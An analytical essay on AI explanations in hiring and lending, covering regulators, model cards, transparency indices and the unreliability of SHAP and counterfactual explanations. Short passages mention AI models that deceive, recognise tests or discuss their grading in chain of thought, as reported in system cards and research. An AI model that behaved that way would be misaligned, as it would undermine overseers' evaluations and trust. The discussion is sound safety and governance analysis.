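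This is political control, which is different from capture by industry. *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*, in Today's General Counsel, describes how a commissioner challenged her removal in court but dropped the case after the Supreme Court confirmed that the president could remove certain officials without cause. A new majority then began reversing earlier rules. Edwards and Veale's example of capture by industry is privacy seals, which private certifiers award to companies for good data protection. For years, certifiers such as TrustE vouched for companies under Safe Harbor, an agreement on sending Europeans' data to the United States, but their seals did not meet European standards.

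One reply is that a hostile government can hinder individuals too. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) stresses that employers will remain liable for unequal outcomes under the Civil Rights Act even if the guidelines disappear. But under the Justice Department's opinion, people who sue must prove that a specific practice caused the unequal outcomes. They must also identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and produce less unequal outcomes. A rejected applicant with a true explanation of only their own rejection could hardly do either. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that only one Supreme Court justice supported.

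A better reply is to avoid depending on one agency. Edwards and Veale want campaign groups and other civil society organisations to be able to review systems alongside regulators. In a summary of its plan quoted by the National Law Review, the EEOC said that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines in their own way. Several independent reviewers are harder to capture than one, though they still need someone to collect the data.

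### Too few experts

The objection that regulators lack staff is harder to answer. In 2017 Edwards and Veale described Europe's data protection authorities as often critically underfunded and short of people with the technical expertise to police algorithms. The AI Office, with about 40 people working on AI safety, is also small for its task. A small office may have little time to check anything beyond the paperwork, and Edwards and Veale worry that compulsory assessments could produce a lot of form-filling and no real change.

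In hiring, though, one competent investigator with the totals for a widely used product can find a problem that affects every applicant the product screens, while a right to an explanation requires each applicant to understand their own case. Individuals also need strong regulators. CK would not have got as far as she did without a data protection authority and a court-appointed expert.

Frontier models are harder to assess, because inspecting one takes specialists whom the developers also want to hire, and no simple ratio shows whether a model would help an attacker. Regulators are therefore better placed to deal with hiring software than with catastrophic risks, even though individuals can do something for themselves about the first and almost nothing about the second. This is a strong reason to give regulators more experts, but it also means that the frontier argument describes what regulators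 should be able to do more accurately than what they can do now.

Regulators can be secretive as well. The US government won't disclose how its testing framework for frontier models works, and the fullest reports under the EU's code go to the AI Office. Some secrecy is sensible. Ananny and Crawford recall that Leonardo da Vinci refused to publish the details of his submarine designs because he feared people would use them to commit murder at the bottom of the sea. A report on how a model helped plan a cyberattack could be dangerous in the same way. But without some disclosure, the public has to take the regulator's word instead of the company's. A regulator could still publish which risks it tested for, what standard the model had to meet and whether it passed.

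### One wronged applicant

The analyst's more basic objection would hold even if the regulator were honest and well staffed. In the invented example, a revised product might accept 300 men but only 290 women, because it misread parental leave as unemployment and rejected ten women it would otherwise have accepted. The ratio would be 0.97, comfortably above the warning level, even though ten women had lost an interview because of a false record. Breaking the figures down into smaller groups, such as women who have recently taken leave, might expose the problem, but the smaller the group, the more easily chance alone produces a large difference.

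A regulator could check for errors directly by comparing a random sample of the extracted records with the original CVs. If those ten errors were the only ones, a check of 200 of the 2,000 CVs would find one on average, and about a third of such checks would find none. Finding one error might be enough to get the software fixed, but it would not get the other nine women their interviews, because nobody would know who they were unless someone checked every CV or showed the applicants their records. Edwards and Veale accept that individual rights "deserve a firm place in the toolbox", and applicants need them most for this kind of mistake.

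## Whom interpretability research and model cards serve now

The analyst and the regulator both rely on others for the explanations and documents they need. So far, engineers at the companies that build AI have benefited most from these. Regulators have got part of what they want, and people in the analyst's position have got very little.

### Explanation tools inside companies

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of how organisations used explanation tools, and it drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use such tools. Most struggled to work out why their models performed badly and hoped explanations would help. One company also wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed to answer complaints.

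The other 30 or so described what their organisations had done. Engineers were the main readers of explanations of individual outputs, which they used to check models before release. In five of the eight examples Bhatt and colleagues list, the explanations went to engineers. In the other three, they went to loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. In one of the five, engineers read counterfactuals for a model concerning access to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, although Wachter and colleagues had meant counterfactuals for the people affected.

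Interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected. The explanations often clashed with what experts in the field believed, partly because models pick up coincidences in their data. This clash made the explanations useful for finding faults but awkward to give to customers. Some took too long to compute, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and a detailed explanation could help someone reconstruct private data. Many organisations also hadn't decided what they wanted explanations for. Withholding an explanation because it clashes with expert belief protects the company more than the customer. If software rejected the analyst because of a coincidence in its training data, the analyst would benefit greatly from knowing.

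Most of the organisations that had deployed these tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. They were probably keener on transparency than the average company, so the gap may have been wider elsewhere.

Later evidence is thinner but broadly consistent. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, still cites Bhatt and colleagues for the finding that engineers mainly use explanations for debugging. It also cites Kaur and colleagues, who showed that data scientists often over-trust and misuse interpretability tools, so even the tools' main users benefit less from them than they think.

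In finance, regulators have become an important audience for explanations of AI. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025), 20 finance professionals ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. One said explainability was "for the regulator mostly". Another, who certifies AI systems, said nobody would approve a system without it. Most of the participants worked in Europe, where the rules are strict, which suggests that a legal duty can change whom explainability tools serve.

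The same interviews show why explanations may stop at the data science team. One participant's business colleagues could not understand charts of SHAP feature attributions, so the participant had to translate them by hand into simple verbal categories. Another used a language model to put SHAP values into plain words. A third warned that such a translation needs constant checking because it may have little to do with the actual input. The bank's recruiters would be in the same position as those business colleagues, and couldn't pass on to the analyst an explanation they didn't understand.

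Much of the guidance on explanations is for "end users". *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from Canada's Vector Institute, uses the term for "clinicians, loan officers, or other domain experts". It accepts that patients and citizens deserve explanations. But it has separate advice for data scientists, business leaders, regulators and these professional users, and none for someone who has been refused a loan.

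### Who can act on interpretability research

Researchers who study models' internals have started to ask whether anyone uses their findings. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging the field by whether people do. They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions "toward non-interpretability objectives", such as making the model safer or more accurate. The action must be a decision people would not have made without the insight.

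They grade work on concreteness, which is how precisely a researcher specifies the action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A paper that only suggests its results "could inform safety research" is low on both. Methods for editing a fact stored in a model's weights are high on both, because researchers have specified the edit and tested what it does.

Orgad and colleagues also list who might act on findings. The right-hand column applies their list to the analyst's case.

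| Audience | What they could do | In the analyst's case |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Choose training data; remove or strengthen particular behaviours | The company that trained the model |
| Deployment engineers | Work out why an application fails | The company that built the screening product |
| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the model's reasoning and improve their own procedures | The bank's recruiters |
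| End users | Trust an output or override it | The bank's recruiters again |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | The national authority or the AI Office |

The table does not include the analyst. Orgad and colleagues discuss research for people in that position, but they treat it as a neighbouring field. It grew out of the study of how people interact with computers and of "algorithmic recourse", meaning what someone could change to get a different result next time. They give the example of raising one's income to get a loan. So researchers are working on explanations for affected people, but largely apart from those who study what happens inside large language models.

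Even for the audiences in the table, the results are modest. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The share across the field could be lower, because one sceptical reviewer was enough to count a paper, or higher, because people who submit to such a workshop are presumably trying to be useful. Orgad and colleagues also point to more telling evidence. Other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom as the reason for a change to a model's training, design or evaluation. In one benchmark of methods for steering language models, prompting and further training often worked better than methods based on the model's internals.

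Orgad and colleagues blame several barriers. Journals and conferences reward new methods more than demonstrations that a method is useful, and many experiments use small models or tasks much simpler than real use. Two other barriers largely determine who can benefit. The methods are technically complex, so applying them requires deep knowledge of model internals and specialised software. Most also require white-box access, which the developers of many frontier models do not grant. Outsiders therefore often cannot examine the frontier models whose dangers researchers often cite to justify interpretability.

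In activation patching, a researcher replaces some of a model's activations with those from a different input and checks whether the output changes. According to Orgad and colleagues, this technique may reveal that a model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details when it makes a clinical prediction. It might also show that a model marks down a CV because of the applicant's age. With a closed model, only the developer could run that test, and the developer has no duty to the applicant under Article 86.

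### What model cards were meant to do

Model documentation was originally meant for a broader audience. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. The proposal responded to cases like that of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition software did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation that came with models at the time, if there was any, contained very little information for buyers about such problems.

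The card has nine sections, including intended uses, training data, test results and ethical considerations. Most importantly, developers report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for combinations with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating against black women because it hired women and hired black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the black people it hired for its factories were men.

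Mitchell and colleagues named seven kinds of reader, from model developers to policymakers. The last was "impacted individuals", who could use the card to understand a model better or "to pursue remedies". If a card for the screening product showed that it made more mistakes about people with career gaps, the analyst would have good grounds for a complaint. But the card would not show whether the software had made a mistake about the analyst's own parental leave.

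Readers soon doubted that the cards suited such a wide audience. An interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but was not sure what the engineer's client needed. Another compared it to the summary of an academic paper. *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) reported a concern that such documents might suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

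### What the cards contain

Almost every popular model now has a card, but the contents vary widely. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters of the models had fields specific to safety. Terms related to information security appeared for 288 models, those related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for 256, and those related to harmful bias for only 183.

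These counts overstate how much the cards disclose, because a single keyword is enough for a card to be counted. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or any failure, and a product provider learns almost nothing from such a warning. They also found almost no relationship between how often people downloaded a model and how thoroughly its developer documented the risks, so popularity alone doesn't seem to lead developers to write better cards.

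A regulator might look for the source of a bias in a model's training data, but information about that data is often missing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 98,000 machine-readable records of what went into models on Hugging Face and found dataset information in 39% of them. Software generated these records and may have missed information that a person would have found.

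Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, looked at 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needed, but only about 20% covered interpretability. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings, which an engineer running one model can cope with but which will make it hard for a regulator to compare 50.

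### What the largest developers disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure by major companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about the consequences. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, and the companies could then respond and disclose more.

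The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 it was in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Mistral lost 37 points in a year, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost less, and IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved.

The fall in the average probably overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure, because Wan and colleagues made the test harder and kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. The scores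 describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced.

The results on risk are the most worrying for a regulator. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM disclosed enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a good result might partly reflect memorized answers. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could help someone sue the developer.

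None of the 100 indicators measures whether a person can get an explanation of a decision made with the model's help. The closest one measures whether users can see intermediate text such as the model's chain of thought. In the analyst's case, the users are the product provider and perhaps the recruiters.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, and on the indicators about how they built their models, they earned around five times as many points on average. There are only four of them, and IBM's perfect score on those indicators raises the average a lot. Still, a business that spends millions on a model can refuse to buy it without proper documentation. A rejected applicant has no such leverage because they aren't a customer of the model developer, the product provider or, in this role, the bank.

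These rankings also depend on what the researchers choose to count. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 models, and put xAI among the best companies, at about 80%. The two studies assessed different sets of models. They also weighted information differently: Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks for information on safety and critical risks, whereas a third of the Index concerns data, computing power and other inputs. A regulator interested in dangerous capabilities could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion about a company from one interested in biased training data.

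### Two system cards from September 2026

The leading developers now publish system cards far longer than the two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has 319 pages. A commentator who regularly reviews these documents admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts the card for the next version at more than 200 pages.

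Anthropic published that card, its *System Card* (2026), on 1 September, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. The table covers main topics in the two cards. For cyberattacks, it also covers OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a companion page to its card.

| Topic | Developer | Who could use it | Value to the bank or the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in coding, knowledge work, maths and science | Anthropic | Companies choosing a model for a product | Slight: general ability is weak evidence of skill at ranking CVs |
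| Extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity on the public version | Anthropic | Regulators; companies whose work the safeguards might block | None |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks, and protections against this | OpenAI | Regulators; people who defend computer networks | None for this decision |
| Alignment: whether the model behaves as its developer intends, including when a test tempts it to misbehave | OpenAI | Regulators; safety researchers; other developers | Indirect: a reason to trust or avoid products built on the model |
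| Whether the model's chain of thought discusses how someone will grade it | OpenAI | Inspectors judging how far to trust the other tests | None |
| Model welfare: whether the model has interests that matter morally | Anthropic | Researchers and philosophers | None |
| Log of changes to the card | OpenAI | Auditors; companies that build on the model | Could show what OpenAI had disclosed when the bank made its decision |

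Expert readers can learn a lot from these cards. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the results against the remaining failures, the signs that the model detected it was being tested, and the limits of OpenAI's monitoring. A regulator could ask the company about each of these, but they would not help the bank write to the analyst.

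Model cards can't reasonably be expected to cover one bank's decision about one CV, because a model developer can't anticipate it. The instructions that the law requires from the product provider are a better source.

Model developers could still publish some results that would help indirectly. If they reported in the model card how often the model invents or misreads facts when it summarises a document, the product provider would know whether to add a check, and the bank would have a reason to show applicants the record extracted from their CVs. This is one of the largest gaps Mamirov and colleagues found. Tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) were worth up to 4 points per model, and the 50 models lost 124 of the 200 available points.

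Bias tests are of limited use to the bank. A common one, BBQ, checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. A model could pass and still rank CVs unfairly, because ranking 400 people against a job description is a different task. A product provider might look for signs of bias in the training data instead, but developers often keep that data secret. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch of Claude Fable 5, lists the model's training data, training methods, architecture and size as undisclosed, even though its model card is long.

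### The case for putting developers first

Some people think it is right that developers benefit most from interpretability research. They argue that the research should first be used to find and fix dangerous behaviour in frontier models, and that only a model's developer can do this.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared a good interpretability method to an MRI scan. A developer would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive, train it to correct them, and scan it again. Amodei described a race between understanding models and making them more powerful, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He also noted that opaque models can't be used for mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain, but he presented this as a limit on where AI can be used, and his main concern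 was models that nobody can control.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly argued in 2025 for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers should work on specific problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. They should measure their progress on proxy tasks, smaller tasks that stand in for the real problem. Orgad and colleagues place the team among those who judge interpretability's usefulness only by whether it serves safety. They themselves prefer a broader standard that includes the needs of human users. But they agree that safety is important, and doubt that anyone can credibly claim a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions.

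A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, so its behaviour alone might not reveal a problem. Examining its internals requires access to the weights, and fixing a problem usually requires the ability to retrain the model. A regulator who discovered a dangerous tendency would have to send the model back to the developer, and an applicant could do nothing about it.

One objection is that developers would be judging themselves. The same company would decide which behaviours count as dangerous, how hard to look for them and whether it had fixed them, and it could lose a lot of money if the release were delayed. The record on disclosure isn't reassuring, since only five of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

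Defenders can reply that giving developers better tools to find faults doesn't mean trusting them to certify that the faults are gone. Inspectors also need methods that work, and developers have the models, computers and specialists to create them. Once a developer publishes a method, outsiders can try it on models whose weights are public, and an authority with enough access can repeat it on the developer's own model.

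This answers much of the objection if developers publish their methods and let outsiders repeat the tests. But the claim that nobody else can act on a model's internals is too strong. Anyone with the skill can examine and alter a model with public weights, and the European Commission can now demand the power to modify a closed model's internal state during an inspection. The claim is mostly true of closed models, but partly because developers choose to keep them closed. They have good reason to fear theft, but it's odd to treat their mostly exclusive access as a natural advantage that entitles them to the research.

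Developers will also tend to look for the problems that worry them. A team searching for deception or sabotage has little reason to check whether a year of parental leave lowers an applicant's score, even if it has the tools to do so.

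## Whether explanations of scoring models can be trusted

Explanation tools help a bank or its applicants only if the explanations are true. The easiest models to check are those that score people from a table of facts, such as income and savings, as many loan models do. A CV is harder because it is free text, so if explanations are unreliable for these simpler cases, they are unlikely to be more reliable for the analyst's CV.

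### A loan score anyone can check

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 40:

score = 4 × income in tens of thousands + 2 × account balance in thousands

An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a balance of 4,000 scores 4 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 28, which is 12 points short.

Each extra thousand in the account adds 2 points, so a balance of 10,000 would be enough. Each extra ten thousand of income adds 4 points, so an income of 80,000 would also be enough. Both statements are true counterfactual explanations. Many other combinations would work too, such as an income of 60,000 with a balance of 8,000. The bank has to choose which explanation to send.

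A feature attribution answers a different question, which is how much each fact contributed to the score of 28. The answer depends on what the bank compares the applicant with. SHAP uses a reference group:

| Reference group | Average income and balance | Score at those averages | Contribution of income | Contribution of balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60,000 and 7,000 | 38 | −4 | −6 |
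| Approved applicants | 75,000 and 8,000 | 46 | −10 | −8 |

In each row, the two contributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. Compared with all applicants, the main reason for the refusal is the low balance. Compared with approved applicants, it is the low income. Both calculations are correct, but an applicant who hears only that income was the main reason may conclude that saving is pointless, when another 6,000 in the account would get them the loan. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the reference data as part of what SHAP measures, not as a technical setting.

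### What SHAP calculates

SHAP borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The contribution of feature j is

Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out j. The term v(J) is the average score when the features in J have the applicant's values and the others have values from the reference group. The second bracket is the change in the average score when feature j also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket weights each change so that the sum is an average over every possible order of switching the features to the applicant's values.

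Two features can be switched in only two orders. Switching income first lowers the score from 38 to 34, a change of −4. Switching the balance first lowers it from 38 to 32, and switching income then lowers it to 28, also a change of −4. The order makes no difference because the formula is additive, meaning each feature contributes separately. For this formula, SHAP only multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the average, which for income is 4 × (5 − 6) = −4.

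Suppose the bank deducts a further 6 points from anyone with both an income below 55,000 and a balance below 5,000. The applicant's score falls to 22. SHAP compares the applicant with one reference applicant, who has an income of 60,000 and a balance of 7,000. Replacing the reference income with the applicant's lowers the score by 4 points if done before replacing the balance, and by 10 if done after. SHAP averages these to give −7 for income, and the same method gives −9 for the balance, so each feature gets half of the penalty. The applicant couldn't tell from −7 and −9 that another 1,000 in the account would remove the whole penalty and raise the score by 8.

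Real models have many such interactions and many more features. An exact calculation for 16 features requires 32,768 combinations of the other features for each one, so general-purpose SHAP software usually estimates the result from a sample of them. Hwang and colleagues ran it twice on the same neural network for the same applicant in German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. The model was confident in refusing this applicant. The top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in the first run, but savings, the checking account and credit history in the second.

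These top-three lists differ as much as two such lists can, but Hwang and colleagues also found substantial disagreement across several datasets and types of model. They used 100 reference records, a number common in SHAP's official tutorials. They cite earlier work in which using 1,000 records gave steadier results but took more computing. The rankings remained unstable even with better sampling methods. A bank could fix the random numbers so that its software always gave the same answer, but this would only hide the problem, because a different choice of random numbers could have produced different reasons.

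### When an explanation is informative

An explanation may be calculated perfectly and still teach the applicant nothing new about how the model behaves. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an informative explanation by starting with all the models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the decision rules out the models that would have decided differently, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other people, it rules out at least one pattern of predictions that the remaining models could have produced before it was given.

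In the loan example, an applicant who knows that the original score is a weighted sum can work out the whole formula from the SHAP values. An income 10,000 below average lowered the score by 4 points, so the weight on income is 4 points per 10,000. A balance 3,000 below average lowered it by 6 points, so the weight on balance is 2 points per 1,000. An applicant who knows nothing about the model learns only that this application lost 4 points for income and 6 for balance, and can't safely conclude anything about a different income or balance.

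Günther and colleagues proved versions of this for several kinds of model. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions anyone has to answer. If the depth is unlimited, SHAP values are uninformative, because a tree can put each other person in the sample into a tiny compartment and give them any score without changing the recipient's SHAP values. If the recipient knows a limit on the depth, SHAP becomes informative, because the limit restricts how many compartments the tree can have. Collecting explanations from any number of other applicants does not help with unlimited trees.

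Counterfactuals do somewhat better. If the bank guarantees that it has found the smallest change that would reverse the decision, the applicant learns that every smaller change would fail, which is informative even for very complex models. Without the guarantee, the applicant learns the model's decision at only one point. Günther and colleagues say that practical software never provides the guarantee because it searches by rules of thumb. This seems a little too sweeping, since *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) describes exact methods that find the smallest change for some models built from decision trees.

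These proofs concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty, which is a demanding standard. A bank's real model is probably much less erratic than the most extreme tree that is mathematically possible, and an applicant might reasonably assume so. The proofs also cover only tabular data. But they apply even when the bank is honest and its software is flawless, so better intentions or clearer writing won't solve the problem. The bank also has to tell the applicant something about how the model behaves.

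### Three assumptions and a card

In a second paper, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, set out what people are likely to assume when they read a counterfactual. An applicant who hears that a balance of 10,000 would be enough will probably assume:

- **Monotonicity:** a balance above 10,000 would also be enough.
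- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the advice will still work if other facts change slightly while the applicant saves, for example if the applicant is two years older by then.
- **Stability around the input:** people in similar circumstances would get the same advice.

The two-line loan formula satisfies the first assumption. It satisfies the second only if the applicant leaves a margin, because a balance of 10,000 gives a score of exactly 40, and the smallest fall in income would bring it below 40. With a balance of 11,000, income could fall to 45,000 before that happened. The third assumption holds for people who earn slightly more than the applicant, but those who earn slightly less would need to save a little more.

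Complex models can violate all three. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict people's incomes from US census data. In one case, working longer hours than the counterfactual suggested turned the favourable prediction back into an unfavourable one. They also proved that, if the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative, and monotonicity alone doesn't change this.

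Their remedy is the Explanation Card, which states in plain language which conclusions the reader may draw. In one example, an applicant refused a loan for lack of savings is advised to open a savings account and save 100 DM (the data predate the euro). According to the card, this works as long as the savings stay above 100 DM and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and advice.

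Without the card's condition about the checking account, someone who has just opened one account might easily open another, reapply with the required savings, and possibly be refused again. An applicant who reads the condition can avoid this, or ask the bank why a checking account should count against anyone. The card would also show if the advice worked only within a tiny range.

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP. It covers the patient and the 50 most similar patients, and shows how far the prediction could move if only one feature, such as age, changed. In one of their heart disease models, SHAP values for age seemed to rise with age, yet making a particular patient older lowered that patient's predicted risk because the contributions of other features changed. A doctor reading an ordinary SHAP chart would have concluded that being older raised the patient's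 predicted risk. The card would show a wide band around the chart to indicate that it shouldn't be trusted.

For these cards, Günther and colleagues trained only decision trees and combinations of them, using public data about credit, income and heart disease. The loan card relies on a single tree, where the conditions are easy to find because they follow from the questions the applicant had to answer. They would be harder to extract from a neural network. Nobody has shown that the cards work for a bank's own model or for text, and Günther and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether people who read a card make fewer mistakes.

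### Explanations chosen by an interested party

The discussion so far has assumed that the bank is trying to help the applicant. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when it isn't. Engineers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan has reason to prefer one that is hard to contest, because it knows the applicant may use the explanation against it.

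The bank would not have to lie, because it can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model. Bordt and colleagues applied four standard attribution methods to one person's result from one model. SHAP gave great weight to the first feature in the table, while another method ranked the ninth feature highest. They also found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit dataset. They conclude that complicated models have no unique "true reason" for a decision, so nobody can prove that the bank picked the wrong explanation.

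That conclusion is right about attributions, but a counterfactual is either true or false, and anyone with access to the model can check it. For example, they can test whether a balance of 10,000 would have got the applicant the loan. The danger is that the bank leaves out a more damaging counterfactual. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman whose lender tells her that she would have got a loan with 10,000 more in income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got it if she were a man.

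Even an auditor may not notice that a company is secretly filtering its explanations. Hinns and colleagues simulated a company that avoided any counterfactual that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When the company claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the person's real data, an auditor who reran its code on ten cases could see that something was wrong. The same ten cases raised no suspicion when the company claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, because many counterfactuals tied for the fewest. Only eight of the first 100 cases revealed the filtering.

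A company can also look at all the counterfactuals first and then announce a selection rule that favours the one it prefers. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect manipulation afterwards. If the bank had to register its selection rule before it saw any applications, it would lose much of its freedom to choose which counterfactual to present.

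A developer can design a model to mislead the methods used to explain it. SHAP, for example, has the model score imaginary people, such as someone with one applicant's income and another's balance, and many of these combinations rarely occur in real life. The model can therefore discriminate against real applicants but treat the imaginary ones fairly, so that the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, lists several demonstrations that such models can fool SHAP and similar methods.

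Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can verify explanations might as well ignore them and test for discrimination directly, because verifying them already requires being able to put test cases through the model. This is good advice for an examiner, but it doesn't help an applicant who has no such access. A bank could give applicants limited access by letting them enter different figures and see whether the result changes.

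### Equally accurate models, different reasons

The bank's choice of model matters even if it has no wish to deceive. Suppose a second formula predicts repayment just as well as the first, with the same pass mark of 40:

score = 5 × income in tens of thousands + 1 × account balance in thousands

The original applicant scores 29 and still doesn't get the loan. But raising the balance to 10,000, as advised, now gives a score of only 35, and the applicant would need 15,000. Income now contributes −5 and the balance −3 compared with all applicants, so the main reason for the refusal has also changed. A different applicant, with an income of 70,000 and a balance of 5,000, scores 38 under the first formula and 40 under the second, and so gets the loan only if the bank happened to pick the second.

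Explanations can also differ between models that agree on real data. Bordt and colleagues used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit dataset, and fewer than half of them changed the decision of another model that had reached the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even when their predictions matched.

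Jabbari measured how this could affect applicants. The experiment used 24 similarly accurate models of the German Credit data. The models were linear, so they added up weighted features much like the loan formula. The applicants studied had been refused by at least half of the models, and each could make changes up to the equivalent of moving one feature by two standard deviations. Within that limit, an average of 92.5% of applicants could gain approval under a given model, but only 57.2% could gain approval under all 24 with a single set of changes.

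With the smaller budget, Jabbari's method found changes that satisfied all 24 models for 57% of applicants. With a budget two and a half times as large, almost everyone could satisfy all 24. So advice that still works after a change of model usually exists, but the applicant has to do more to follow it. It may also fail on models that nobody considered. The changes that Jabbari's method found with the smaller budget satisfied all of a further 50 models for only 35.5%. People take months or years to save money, and the bank may replace its model in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies promise to honour their counterfactuals for a certain period, which would deal with this fairly well.

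Multiplicity can also give people grounds to complain. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that when the same selection process produces several models that perform almost equally well, their predictions are equally justified. Unless the bank has a good reason to prefer its own formula, the applicant with 70,000 and 5,000 can fairly ask why it shouldn't use the other one. Even a faithful explanation of the bank's formula would not reveal that the other one existed.

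### What simple models solve, and what they cost

One response, which Rudin also supports for other reasons, is to use a model that people can read in full. If the bank publishes the two-line loan formula, applicants can work out every counterfactual and compare themselves with any reference group. The bank can still choose what to emphasise in its letter, but it can no longer hide how the formula treats them. The Court of Justice was right to doubt that a complex formula would help an ordinary person, but most people could follow this one with a worked example.

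The model has to be simple. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP stays uninformative even for additive models if each feature's separate contribution can be arbitrarily complicated. Simplicity also doesn't determine which model the bank should use, since all 24 of the models that disagreed on the German Credit dataset were linear. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this against a company trying to cheat.

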